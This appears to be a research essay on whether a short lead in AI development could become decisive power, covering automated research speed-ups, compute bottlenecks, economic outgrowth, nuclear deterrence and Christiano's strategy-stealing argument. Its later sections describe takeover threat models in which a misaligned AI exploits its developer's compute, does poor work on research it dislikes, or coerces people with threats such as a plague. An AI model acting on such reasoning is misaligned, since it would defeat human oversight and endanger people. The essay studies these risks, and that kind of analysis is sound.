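OpenAI admits that the amount of test text is small. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the scores. Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not have caused it. gw attributes it to two years of delayed research, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model at the start of the steep fall in similar terms. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to contribute to a burst of discoveries in training algorithms as early as 2027, but this is a forecast.

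In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models. In October, Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* reported, citing a securities filing, that each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

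Writing more code does not necessarily speed up research by the same factor. A reader commenting on an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR considers a case in which coding took half of everyone's time and the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If no code is wasted, even instant coding could then only double the amount of code. A 45-fold increase in code means either that the other work is not a strict bottleneck or that much of the new code has little value. For example, Anthropic's engineers may test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

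Anthropic also has a formal threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it meets when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed its early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

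These figures all compare a developer with its own past, not with its rivals, who may be speeding up as well. The closest thing to a measure of the lead is the lag of open-weight models on the ECI, which grew by only a month between October 2025 and May 2026. Under the constant-lag example, the lag would have changed little even if the leaders had sped up. If their pace had doubled to 28 points a year, a four-month lag would correspond to about 9 points, close to the average gap of 8 that Epoch AI measured. But the timing of a few releases could produce the same numbers.

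### Experiments still need chips

An AI system doing research still needs compute to test its good ideas. If research needed labour and experiments in fixed proportions, 900 times the labour on the same chips would produce almost no extra progress.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. One objection is that a compute bottleneck would break the second step. Davidson argues that METR's findings rule out the strongest versions of this objection, because labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without compute growing any faster. The findings don't rule out a later bottleneck, which Davidson always found more plausible. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but is far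 from inevitable, and that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion.

Forethought responds to the compute bottleneck by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute an experiment needs, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. Automated researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and make fewer mistakes. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites five researchers who estimated how much full automation would speed up AI progress, taking such bottlenecks into account. Their estimates ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged about 5.

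A compute bottleneck has two opposite effects on a lead. It makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but also means the developer with the most chips makes the most discoveries. A follower could not get around the bottleneck by hiring smarter people or obtaining a better AI researcher.

Training takes time as well as chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time taken by each cycle of AI improving AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation of AI takes three months to train, a follower four months behind is only one or two generations behind, however able the AI researchers are. If better algorithms cut training to two weeks, the same four months would cover eight or nine generations.

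Some research is also hard for AI to learn because nobody can quickly check the results. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of research judgement. The first is choosing small experiments whose gains carry over to large models, which a company can check by training a large model. The second is knowing whether a higher test score reflects anything of real value. In ronbodkin's model, AI that is better than top experts across the board arrives in June 2027 if both improve equally fast, but in February 2029 if the second improves only a sixth as fast. Such a delay would give followers more time, since people would still do an important part of the leader's research.

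### Do past gains overstate the loop?

Estimates of r may be too high for a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research input, but some of the measured gains came from using known algorithms in ever larger training runs, where they work best.

Davidson replied in November 2026 that the resulting error is probably small, because companies seem to compare models only months or a year apart. The reply gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations.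 If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

Even a small correction can matter, though, because Forethought's median for r is close to 1. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between 3.3 and 2.5 would lower an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9, which changes the forecast from acceleration to slowdown. Davidson made up the 3.3 and 2.5, so this example shows only how sensitive the forecast is. He asks AI companies to publish the real figures.

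### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026). For example, if a 10% improvement in AI sped up research enough to produce a further improvement of 1% to 2%, which produced a still smaller one, the improvements would add up to about 11% to 12.5% and then stop. For the loop to sustain itself, each improvement would have to produce another of the same size.

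Naam gives several reasons to expect only a weak feedback loop. Real AI research is harder than the benchmarks on which AI does well, and impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns in practice. Companies have needed exponentially more resources to maintain the same pace of progress, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

That last argument is weaker now, because Naam wrote in September 2026, before METR's assessment and before OpenAI published its loss figures. The point about rising resources still stands, and Cotra accepts it, which is why her estimate of the current speed-up of researchers is higher than the amount needed to double progress at the start. If AI has to help more every year just to keep progress at the new pace, the pace can easily double without the loop being able to sustain itself.

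But leads would still matter if Naam is right. He expects incredibly rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and in the example the gap tripled without runaway growth. His argument does count against the most extreme outcome, in which a lead of a few months becomes a gap of decades.

### Can people copy fast enough?

Competitors can keep pace by copying a leader whose research has tripled in speed if reproducing an improvement takes a third of the time that finding it took before the speedup. If the leader's research became ten times as fast, they would have to reproduce improvements in a tenth of that time.

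Suppose the leader starts four months ahead and triples its research speed, while the follower's staff can't exceed the old pace. A year later, the leader is ahead by 28 months of progress at the old pace, and the follower has reached the point the leader passed more than nine months earlier.

Automation may also leave competitors less to copy. When AI makes a discovery, fewer people may understand it well enough to take it to a new employer. Leading developers have more reason for secrecy too. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's report removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI, by contrast, published its loss figures, although its chief scientist acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of its position. The figures show how far OpenAI has come but reveal little about its methods.

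On the other hand, AI systems that do research may leave detailed written records of every experiment. A spy who obtained those records could learn far more than a departing employee could remember.

### Renting or downloading a researcher

Followers can also use AI to do the copying and their own research. Alibaba and Z.ai have already used Claude in this way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models that anyone can buy access to. On tasks with checkable answers, the best models succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

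A rented model can be noticeably worse than the leader's own and still give a follower much of the benefit. Suppose the leader's internal AI multiplies its research labour by ten and the best model on sale multiplies the follower's by four. If labour and experiments matter equally, the leader's software research speeds up 3.2-fold and the follower's twofold. Without rented AI, the follower's research would not speed up.

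Renting also partly eases a chip shortage, because the model runs on the seller's chips. But the follower still needs its own chips for experiments, and it has to pay for every hour of the model's work, while the leader can run its model at cost. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have stronger models than the public does and use something like 10,000 times as much compute to run them. His estimate is informal, but it suggests that a follower with access to the same model can still have much less research capacity.

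A leading developer can decide which models to sell access to, and when. If it uses each new model internally for three months before selling access, rivals that rely on its models for research will always be using ones that are at least three months old. Denying access only to rivals would be harder, because a competitor's research looks much like any other customer's programming, and resellers can hide who the customer is.

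A leader has no such control over open-weight models. The best ones are about four months behind, so the constant-lag example may describe them well. Each time the leaders get a better AI researcher, everyone else can download a comparable one some months later. This helps a large follower much more than a small one, which has fewer chips to divide between running copies of the AI researcher and running the copies' experiments.

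## When does a lead in time become power over rivals?

A lead of a few months gives a developer power over its rivals only if it can use those months to do something they can't undo after catching up. Aschenbrenner is confident that a developer could do this. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage".

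### Bostrom's case for a single winner

Bostrom's argument, as Katja Grace summarises it, depends on how much more capable the leader's AI is than its rivals', not directly on how far ahead the leader is in time. In the historical races he considers, the leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Such a lead would matter most if AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a few weeks, because a project one month behind might still have roughly human-level AI when the leader reached superintelligence.

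He also lists things that could widen or narrow the gap, such as how easily ideas spread and whether governments regulate the winner or confiscate its gains. An AI project might also avoid the problem of keeping a large staff loyal, which limits most human organisations.

A government would probably decline a gamble with even odds of world supremacy or its own destruction. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a group of people to take such a gamble.

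Readers of Grace's summary argued over the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated states of millions. Some pointed out that the Spaniards also brought deadly diseases and had many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, replied that a powerful AI could find allies too, for example by advising one side in a war between humans. If so, the leader would need a smaller advantage than if it fought alone, but it would also need time to win people over.

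### Many projects close together

Christiano expects AI to spread as most technologies have. In a reply published with Grace's summary, he argues that a small group with better technology usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. Such a group also has a strong reason to sell or lease what it invents, because a technology earns more when more people use it. In wartime, countries share technology with their allies until only a few coalitions are left, none of them far ahead.

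He estimated in 2014 that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. That would give it the equivalent of $10 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of today's world output. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so it would need to become only 200 times as productive to reach the same figure. That is still far more than the doubled pace of progress that METR measured at Anthropic.

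One reader objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could overpower a few armies or steal what others made. Christiano answered that AI seems better suited to productive work than to war, and that governments are more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company is to seize theirs. The one way he saw for a small group to win was if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, in which case a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01% to 90%. But investors who saw this coming would bid up chip prices and researchers' pay beforehand.

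Grace adds that AI could become more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage. If a company sells its AI to thousands of organisations, the copies work for different customers and don't act as a single power.

### Could gradual progress still produce a winner?

Christiano forecasts that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even if this is right, there is at least a 30% chance that one project could take over the world if it chose to.

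His evidence is that a 30-year lead was enormous in the industrial era. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks a single ship of a new type could often have beaten a whole fleet of the old one. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If technology changes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as 30 years was then. By this reasoning, American models' seven-month lead over Chinese ones would be enough if change became about 50 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

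Kokotajlo then explains how a project could keep such a lead without inventing more than everyone else combined. Every project can use public discoveries as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas, even if the rest of the world discovers far more. Spies would get some of the secrets, but he doubts that leaks would speed up as much as research, because people would still do the spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

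The leader would also need money while it kept its technology off the market. Kokotajlo pointed to DeepMind, whose parent company had covered its losses for years. That example is weaker now that leading developers spend tens of billions of dollars a year and need customers to help cover the cost.

His example also contains an arithmetic error. He says that if the leader's advantage fell to six months, it would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. With change 10 to 100 times as fast, six months would be like 5 to 50 years. It would reach his 30-year standard only if change were at least 60 times as fast.

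A deeper problem with the 1910 comparison is that a modern state moved back in time would lose its trade and supplies. Germany in 1939 relied on imports, and the Europe of 1910 could not have produced enough fuel and steel to keep German tanks running. Perhaps Germany could have seized western Europe's factories before it ran out, then rebuilt its own industry around them within a year or two. A leading AI project would have a similar supply problem, because even if its software were decades ahead, it would depend on chip factories, power stations and mines that were not.

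### Why hoarding ideas is not enough

Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had made a more serious mistake in his argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose a leader has 300 secret ideas and its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, so they need three years to catch up with what it knows today. If everyone's progress becomes ten times as fast, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year and need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

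Whether a lead in time becomes power over rivals depends on where the leader's progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are instead public discoveries that everyone can use, it is as if most of the acceleration came from a strong wind behind both cars. The distance then grows only a little, and the time between them shrinks a lot.

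In the earlier example, a follower with a constant lag of four months had to wait until its own model was good enough to triple its research speed. If both developers had instead rented the same AI researcher on the same day, both would have sped up at once. The follower would still have been behind by four months of progress at the old pace, but at triple the speed its calendar lag would have fallen to about six weeks. Secret internal models make the leaders more like the two cars without wind, while open-weight models and models for sale strengthen the wind.

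Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage during such rapid change, and that leads of that length are fairly common. He no longer believed that a leader could easily keep such a lead, though it might if progress were concentrated enough. He suggested that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

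Kokotajlo and Christiano turned out to disagree less than they had thought. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company that gained control of the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some trickery, not one at war with it.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

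A leader might gain overwhelming power without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country with the best AI could become richer than all the others combined. When countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. But if AI and robots can do all human work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which then produce more output to spend on still more, so growth gets faster as the economy gets bigger. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect growth to accelerate this way.

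A simple equation for this kind of growth is

dy/dt = y^(1+e)

Here y is a country's output, in suitable units, and e sets how strongly growth accelerates. If e is 0, growth is exponential. If e is greater than 0, output is

y = (e(T − t))^(−1/e)

which becomes infinite at time T. No real economy can do this, so the equation can apply only until physical limits slow growth down. A follower on the same path with a delay d has the output that the leader had d years earlier. The leader's output is therefore larger than the follower's by the ratio

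((T + d − t) / (T − t))^(1/e)

The table shows this ratio for a delay of six months.

| Time left before T | Leader's output relative to follower's, e = 1 | Same ratio, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 months | 3 | 9 |
| 1 month | 7 | 49 |
| 1 week | 27 | 729 |

The leader gets far ahead only when its economy can double in much less time than the follower's delay. With e = 1, the case Davidson plots, each doubling takes half the time left before T. A year before T, the leader's economy doubles in six months and is only 1.5 times as large as the follower's. A month before T, it doubles in about two weeks and is seven times as large.

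Davidson estimates that the number of factories and machines would double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, the leader would have only 1.4 times as many as a rival six months behind. He thinks a doubling time of weeks may eventually be possible.

A difference in economic size can matter more than a few months of better AI. Suppose one country's economy is 50% larger than another's. At 3% growth, the smaller country is about 14 years behind. If both later reach a point where output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the larger economy becomes 128 times the size of the smaller one.

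Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other 75% could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to start with. He suggests that the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. A similar change in America's size relative to everyone else would give it about 70%. But Britain went from 1% to 8%, which left most of the world economy outside its borders, and growing from 25% to 70% would be very different. The United States and its main allies already produce slightly more than half of world output, so they would meet Davidson's condition if they all stayed together.

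Davidson also considers whether a single AI company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it had $1 trillion of factories and machines, and nine months before rivals matched its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake it in that time. Doubling once a year would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. Davidson later decided that a software intelligence explosion would make very fast doubling more plausible, because the company would then have much better AI to design its machines. He still thinks a single company is unlikely to outgrow the world.

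### Keeping the technology at home

Producing more than half of world output isn't enough if other countries can copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt existing inventions. The leader would have to accept slower growth for a while, stop its own companies from selling their best technology, and prevent rivals from copying the rest. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort of this kind.

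American companies would have strong reasons to resist. An AI that can design better robots is worth more if it can use factories and workers all over the world, and most of them are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI teaching workers in Germany to build advanced machines in German factories. The companies would earn a lot, but engineers in Germany could study the machines. If one American company refused to sell access to its AI, a competitor might sell access instead.

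He sees two likely ways for a country to overcome this resistance. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy. Or the United States and its allies might extend their current chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members of such an alliance would have to worry that some of them might later outgrow the others. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can try to outgrow the other 25. A shared ideology or a binding agreement might prevent this.

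How much effort followers need to copy a leader's new machines depends partly on their own AI. If their AI were only slightly worse than the leader's, they might copy the machines very quickly, since they would start with a working product to examine.

Physical bottlenecks also limit the leader. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories can't easily replace. An AI company with a six-month lead might offer to improve those machines in return for most of the profits, but ASML could wait six months and make a deal with a rival that had caught up. A leader that tried to replace its suppliers might use up much of its lead before it had a working factory.

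If a country did become much richer than the others, it could try to make its position permanent by expanding into space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If it controlled most of the rest before its rivals could get there, it would keep its advantage even after they had copied all its technology.

### Nuclear weapons limit what a leader can demand

An economic lead doesn't by itself let a country dictate terms to a nuclear power. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States can't force Russia to give up territory or change its government. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this point in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. They argue that rivals can't completely dominate a country as long as it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike of its own.

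AI might remove this protection by helping a country find and destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to stop a counterattack. Launchers that move by road look like the easiest target, because AI is good at spotting patterns in many satellite images. But the defender could cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive its launchers faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

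Submarines are much harder to find. Radar doesn't work well under water, the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would need to destroy every submarine at almost the same time. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 60% chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99% chance for each, there would be about a one in ten chance that at least one survived. A breakthrough that exposed every submarine at once would change this, but the attacker could not test it fully before relying on it.

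Cyberattacks may be a more plausible route, because networks link even the deepest command bunker to the weapons, but such attacks are just as hard to rehearse against the real target. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

Others worry more about the danger. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that military planners have long considered striking first to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* doubts that superior intelligence would win many battles outright, but acknowledges that speed might. Winter-Levy agrees that very fast progress could leave states vulnerable if they adapted too slowly. Better analysis of intelligence already collected would be especially dangerous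 because rivals might not notice it, whereas they could see new missile defences or sensors in the sea.

The strongest country has not always used such an advantage. For several years after 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs, but it didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. American leaders doubted the public would accept a surprise attack and didn't want to start another war. A reader of Grace's summary also noted that destroying a few cities might not have defeated the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

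Nuclear deterrence still leaves many rivals exposed to the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its opponents without overturning that balance. A weapon that could suddenly disable a country's power grid might give a state subnuclear dominance. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and neither do rival companies, so a leader could gain a great deal of power over them while China and Russia remained safe from conquest.

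### Rivals might strike first

A country that expected to fall hopelessly behind might attack the leading AI project before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such attacks already restrains the great powers, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state would see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its survival whether the rival kept control of the AI or lost it.

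An attacker could start with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. If those failed, it could fire missiles at the data centre. Secret sabotage would be hard to prove, since training runs often go wrong without it. Building a data centre deep underground would protect it from missiles, but would take three to five times as long and leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

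The threat can stop a leader only if rivals notice the dangerous project in time and are willing to risk retaliation. A huge new data centre is easy to see from space, but a software intelligence explosion could take place with little outward sign in data centres that already serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services, but a leader that wanted to win would have strong reason to refuse them.

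Sabotage could also help the leader. A country with the best AI for cyberattacks might disable its followers' projects more easily than they could disable its own. That would lengthen a lead of a few months even if the leader made no further progress. The threat of sabotage is therefore most likely to restrain a leader early on, while its rivals can still do it serious damage.

### Coalitions against the leader

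Followers could combine their resources, but this would help some much more than others. If five American developers had equal compute and four of them merged, the new company would have four times as much compute as the fifth. By the naive formula, that is equivalent to a lead of about seven months, enough to cancel a typical lead. Chinese developers would gain less, since even five of them together would have less compute than one American developer.

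Members would also have to share their secrets with one another while hiding them from the leader. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few very able people talking face to face. This reason will matter less as AI does more of the research. Even if a coalition stopped the leader, it might not restore a balance of power. Kokotajlo points out that the coalition would be a new leading project, which might use its advantage just as the old one would have.

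Controlling supplies may be easier than merging research. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea make things that American chip companies need, so an American project that threatened them would endanger its own expansion. These countries have more influence over a leader that needs new factories than over one that can achieve its aims with the chips it already has.

### The leader's own government

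A company can't easily use its lead against the country it operates in. Its staff live there, its data centres need electricity and permits, and the police can enter its offices. In Grace's summary, Bostrom expects powerful states to monitor AI projects or take control of them if they see an intelligence explosion coming. He thought a small secret project might escape notice. That seems unlikely for today's leading developers, given the size of their data centres.

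The American government showed how quickly it could act in 2026, when it briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's best models. But seizing the leading company would only transfer its power to the government, which would have the same AI and could add an army, tax revenue and the compute of other companies. The possibility of seizure makes it more likely that some country will gain a large advantage, even if it makes a takeover by a private company less likely.

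A leading company might also influence the government. Davidson describes one that lobbies hard, fights antitrust cases in court and tries to make officials depend on its services. If the company's AI did most of the government's work, officials might find it hard to turn against the company. Governments have so far kept the power to regulate companies they depend on, but none of those companies could replace most of a government's staff.

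### Anthropic's case for a national lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies should try to get 12 to 24 months ahead of China. The company recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best AI for automated repression and cyberattacks. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these policies, since they would weaken its Chinese competitors and promote American AI abroad.

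Anthropic describes a continuing contest in which the leader has more influence over the rules, rather than a race with a finish line. Its argument doesn't require a decisive strategic advantage. It also says that having the best model isn't enough, because China could gain an advantage by deploying slightly worse AI faster. A lead of a year or two might give democracies a stronger position in negotiations and time to fix weaknesses in their software before an opponent could find them.

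A lead of that length would be hard to achieve with chip controls alone. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the naive formula, that ratio gives a lead of just under 12 months, and only if Chinese developers gain nothing extra from distillation or other copying. A 24-month lead would require about 140 times as much compute. Anthropic expects the extra compute to produce better algorithms, which would widen the lead further.

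The value of the lead would depend on how quickly governments can put new AI to work. Anthropic says a state could use a new military capability in weeks. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that armed forces usually take much longer, because they have to test new systems, rewrite their plans and change how they make decisions. A state may need only weeks to find flaws in a rival's software, but replacing an army's weapons could take longer than the lead lasts.

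## Does it matter whose AI is aligned?

If a developer loses control of its AI, the developer's chips and fast research become the AI's advantages. So the claim that resources win "regardless of alignment" can be true of competition between AIs, but not of competition between their developers.

### Four cases

Suppose a leader has enough compute for its AI to prevail over a follower's. The claim that resources win then has these implications:

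| | Follower's AI is aligned | Follower's AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's AI is aligned** | The leader gets what it wants | The leader contains the follower's AI |
| **Leader's AI is misaligned** | The leader's AI gets what it wants, and the follower can't stop it | The leader's AI gets what it wants, and neither developer benefits |

If both AIs are aligned, the outcome depends on what the leader wants. An AI that faithfully serves a would-be dictator is aligned too.

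A lead held by a misaligned AI protects nobody, including the company that built it. Extra compute for that AI makes matters worse, because trailing developers with aligned AI are less able to resist it. Suppose that hurrying raises a developer's chance of building the AI that prevails from 50% to 80%, but lowers the chance that this AI is aligned from 90% to 50%. The developer's own chance of winning, which requires its AI to be aligned, falls from 45% to 40%, and the chance that its misaligned AI prevails rises from 5% to 40%.

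Alignment can also affect which AI wins. A misaligned AI can use its developer's compute only until the developer notices the misalignment and shuts it down, and it may do poor work on research that doesn't serve its goals.

Other developers might join forces against it, but only if their own AIs are aligned. If each of five companies had an independent 10% chance of building a misaligned AI, the chance that all five would do so is about 1 in 100,000. But developers train their models in similar ways, and if a shared method caused the misalignment, that chance could be close to 10%.

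### The strategy-stealing argument

The most careful analysis covers the case where most of the world's AI is aligned and a little is not. Christiano imagines that people control 99% of the world's resources and misaligned AI controls 1%. If people divide into 99 equal groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so people would keep about 99% of the total.

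The answer depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a comparable strategy that gains them a similar amount of influence. For example, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips might begin by making money, and an aligned AI could make money in the same way for its owners. The people's influence has to be flexible, so that they can decide later how to use it, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

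The symmetry argument behind the example comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In these games, players divide a fixed total under rules that treat everyone alike. Suppose a coalition has at least k/(k + 1) of the players, where k is a whole number, and knows how its opponents choose their actions. It can form k groups, each as large as the opposing side, and have each group independently choose its actions the same way the opponents do. By symmetry, each group can expect the same share as the opponents, so the opponents can't expect more than 1/(k + 1) of the total.

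If each unit of compute counted as a player, a leader with ten times the follower's compute could secure 10/11 of the total, or about 91%. But the share a coalition can guarantee itself rises in steps, so a coalition with slightly less than two thirds of the players can be sure of only half.

Some games reward a majority much more. Taylor describes one in which every player picks an action and those who made the most popular choice share the prize. If 51 out of 100 players secretly agree on an action chosen at random from a million possibilities, they take practically everything. A minority therefore can't guarantee itself any meaningful share.

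The theorem's general guarantee gives the larger side only a proportional share, which is much less than the power to defeat its opponent. The theorem also leaves out differences between the players' situations. For example, a company with no factories can't use a chip maker's strategy. Taylor suggests treating a strategy as a way of turning one's own situation into resources, but says it isn't obvious how to copy such a strategy. Christiano answers that an aligned AI doesn't have to watch and imitate its rival, because it can use the same planning methods the rival used.

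### Eleven ways the assumption can fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption can fail and considers AI alignment the most important. If every smart AI inevitably wanted paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for people who wanted paperclips.

Several of the others come from human weakness. People need food and a healthy environment, so an AI without those needs could threaten them with a plague, and they couldn't make the same threat back. An aligned AI that does whatever its owner wants is vulnerable to anyone who can manipulate the owner. And persuasion may work better for simple ideologies than for subtle values, which would give supporters of those ideologies a method that others can't use.

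A side that cares less about disaster can make threats that its opponents can't copy. In Christiano's example, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. He is unsure how serious this problem is. He worries less about AI that takes big risks with dangerous technology, because he thinks extinction is much easier to cause on purpose than by accident.

AIs with explicit goals may also find it easier than people do to combine their efforts. People care about things other than long-run influence. If people control 99% of resources but spend only a tenth of their share on influencing the future, while an AI with the other 1% spends all of it, the AI accounts for about 9% of that spending.

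The remaining items, which Christiano considers less pressing, are changes in values from one generation to the next, institutions that pursue their own aims, and the possibility that civilisations like ours are simulations. He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to start from. Several readers found this conclusion less convincing than his list.

### What the critics say

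Wei Dai, a computer scientist who debated the assumption with Christiano, argued that an AI can't both defer to people and plan as well as an AI that doesn't. Someone playing chess against a superhuman program may see that it is taking the better squares, but can't stop it without letting another program choose every move. Christiano replied that people could ask their AI to gather whatever resources other AIs find useful, and still decide for themselves how to use them. That would work for money and chips, but it is harder to see how people would stay in control of a strategy they couldn't understand.

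Other critics point out that copying comes too late against an opponent who can win with a single attack. If two equally quick cowboys duel, the one who waits to see what the other does will lose. Defenders answer that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy be available, and either cowboy could have shot first. But people who don't know they have an enemy have no reason to shoot. One critic thinks that with today's technology, a hostile group with 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning.

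Taylor's proof also assumes a fixed total, while a war or an AI disaster could destroy much of what the two sides are competing for. A small game shows how this can favour the more reckless side. Developers A and B take turns, A first, and each can launch a risky AI, wait, or concede. Launching gives a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning. They value the outcomes differently:

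| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both are ruined | 0 | 0 |

B will launch on its turn, because it expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from launching and only 1.5 from waiting. A can therefore expect 1.8 from launching first, 1.2 from waiting, and 2 from conceding. A concedes, and B wins without launching. The two developers had the same options and chances of success, but A cared more about avoiding ruin.

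Defenders of strategy-stealing say that once people have solved alignment, the competition is mostly for a fixed stock of long-run resources. That argument doesn't help much during a race to build the first very powerful AI, when developers may not have solved alignment.

### Good values may be a disadvantage

Even a perfectly aligned AI might lose to its competitors. In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated an AI's work from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard's work serves the parents' values. In the same way, AI could work for people whose own labour was no longer worth anything. But some values make it harder to compete, so an AI that refuses to lie, cheat or steal may lose to one that doesn't refuse.

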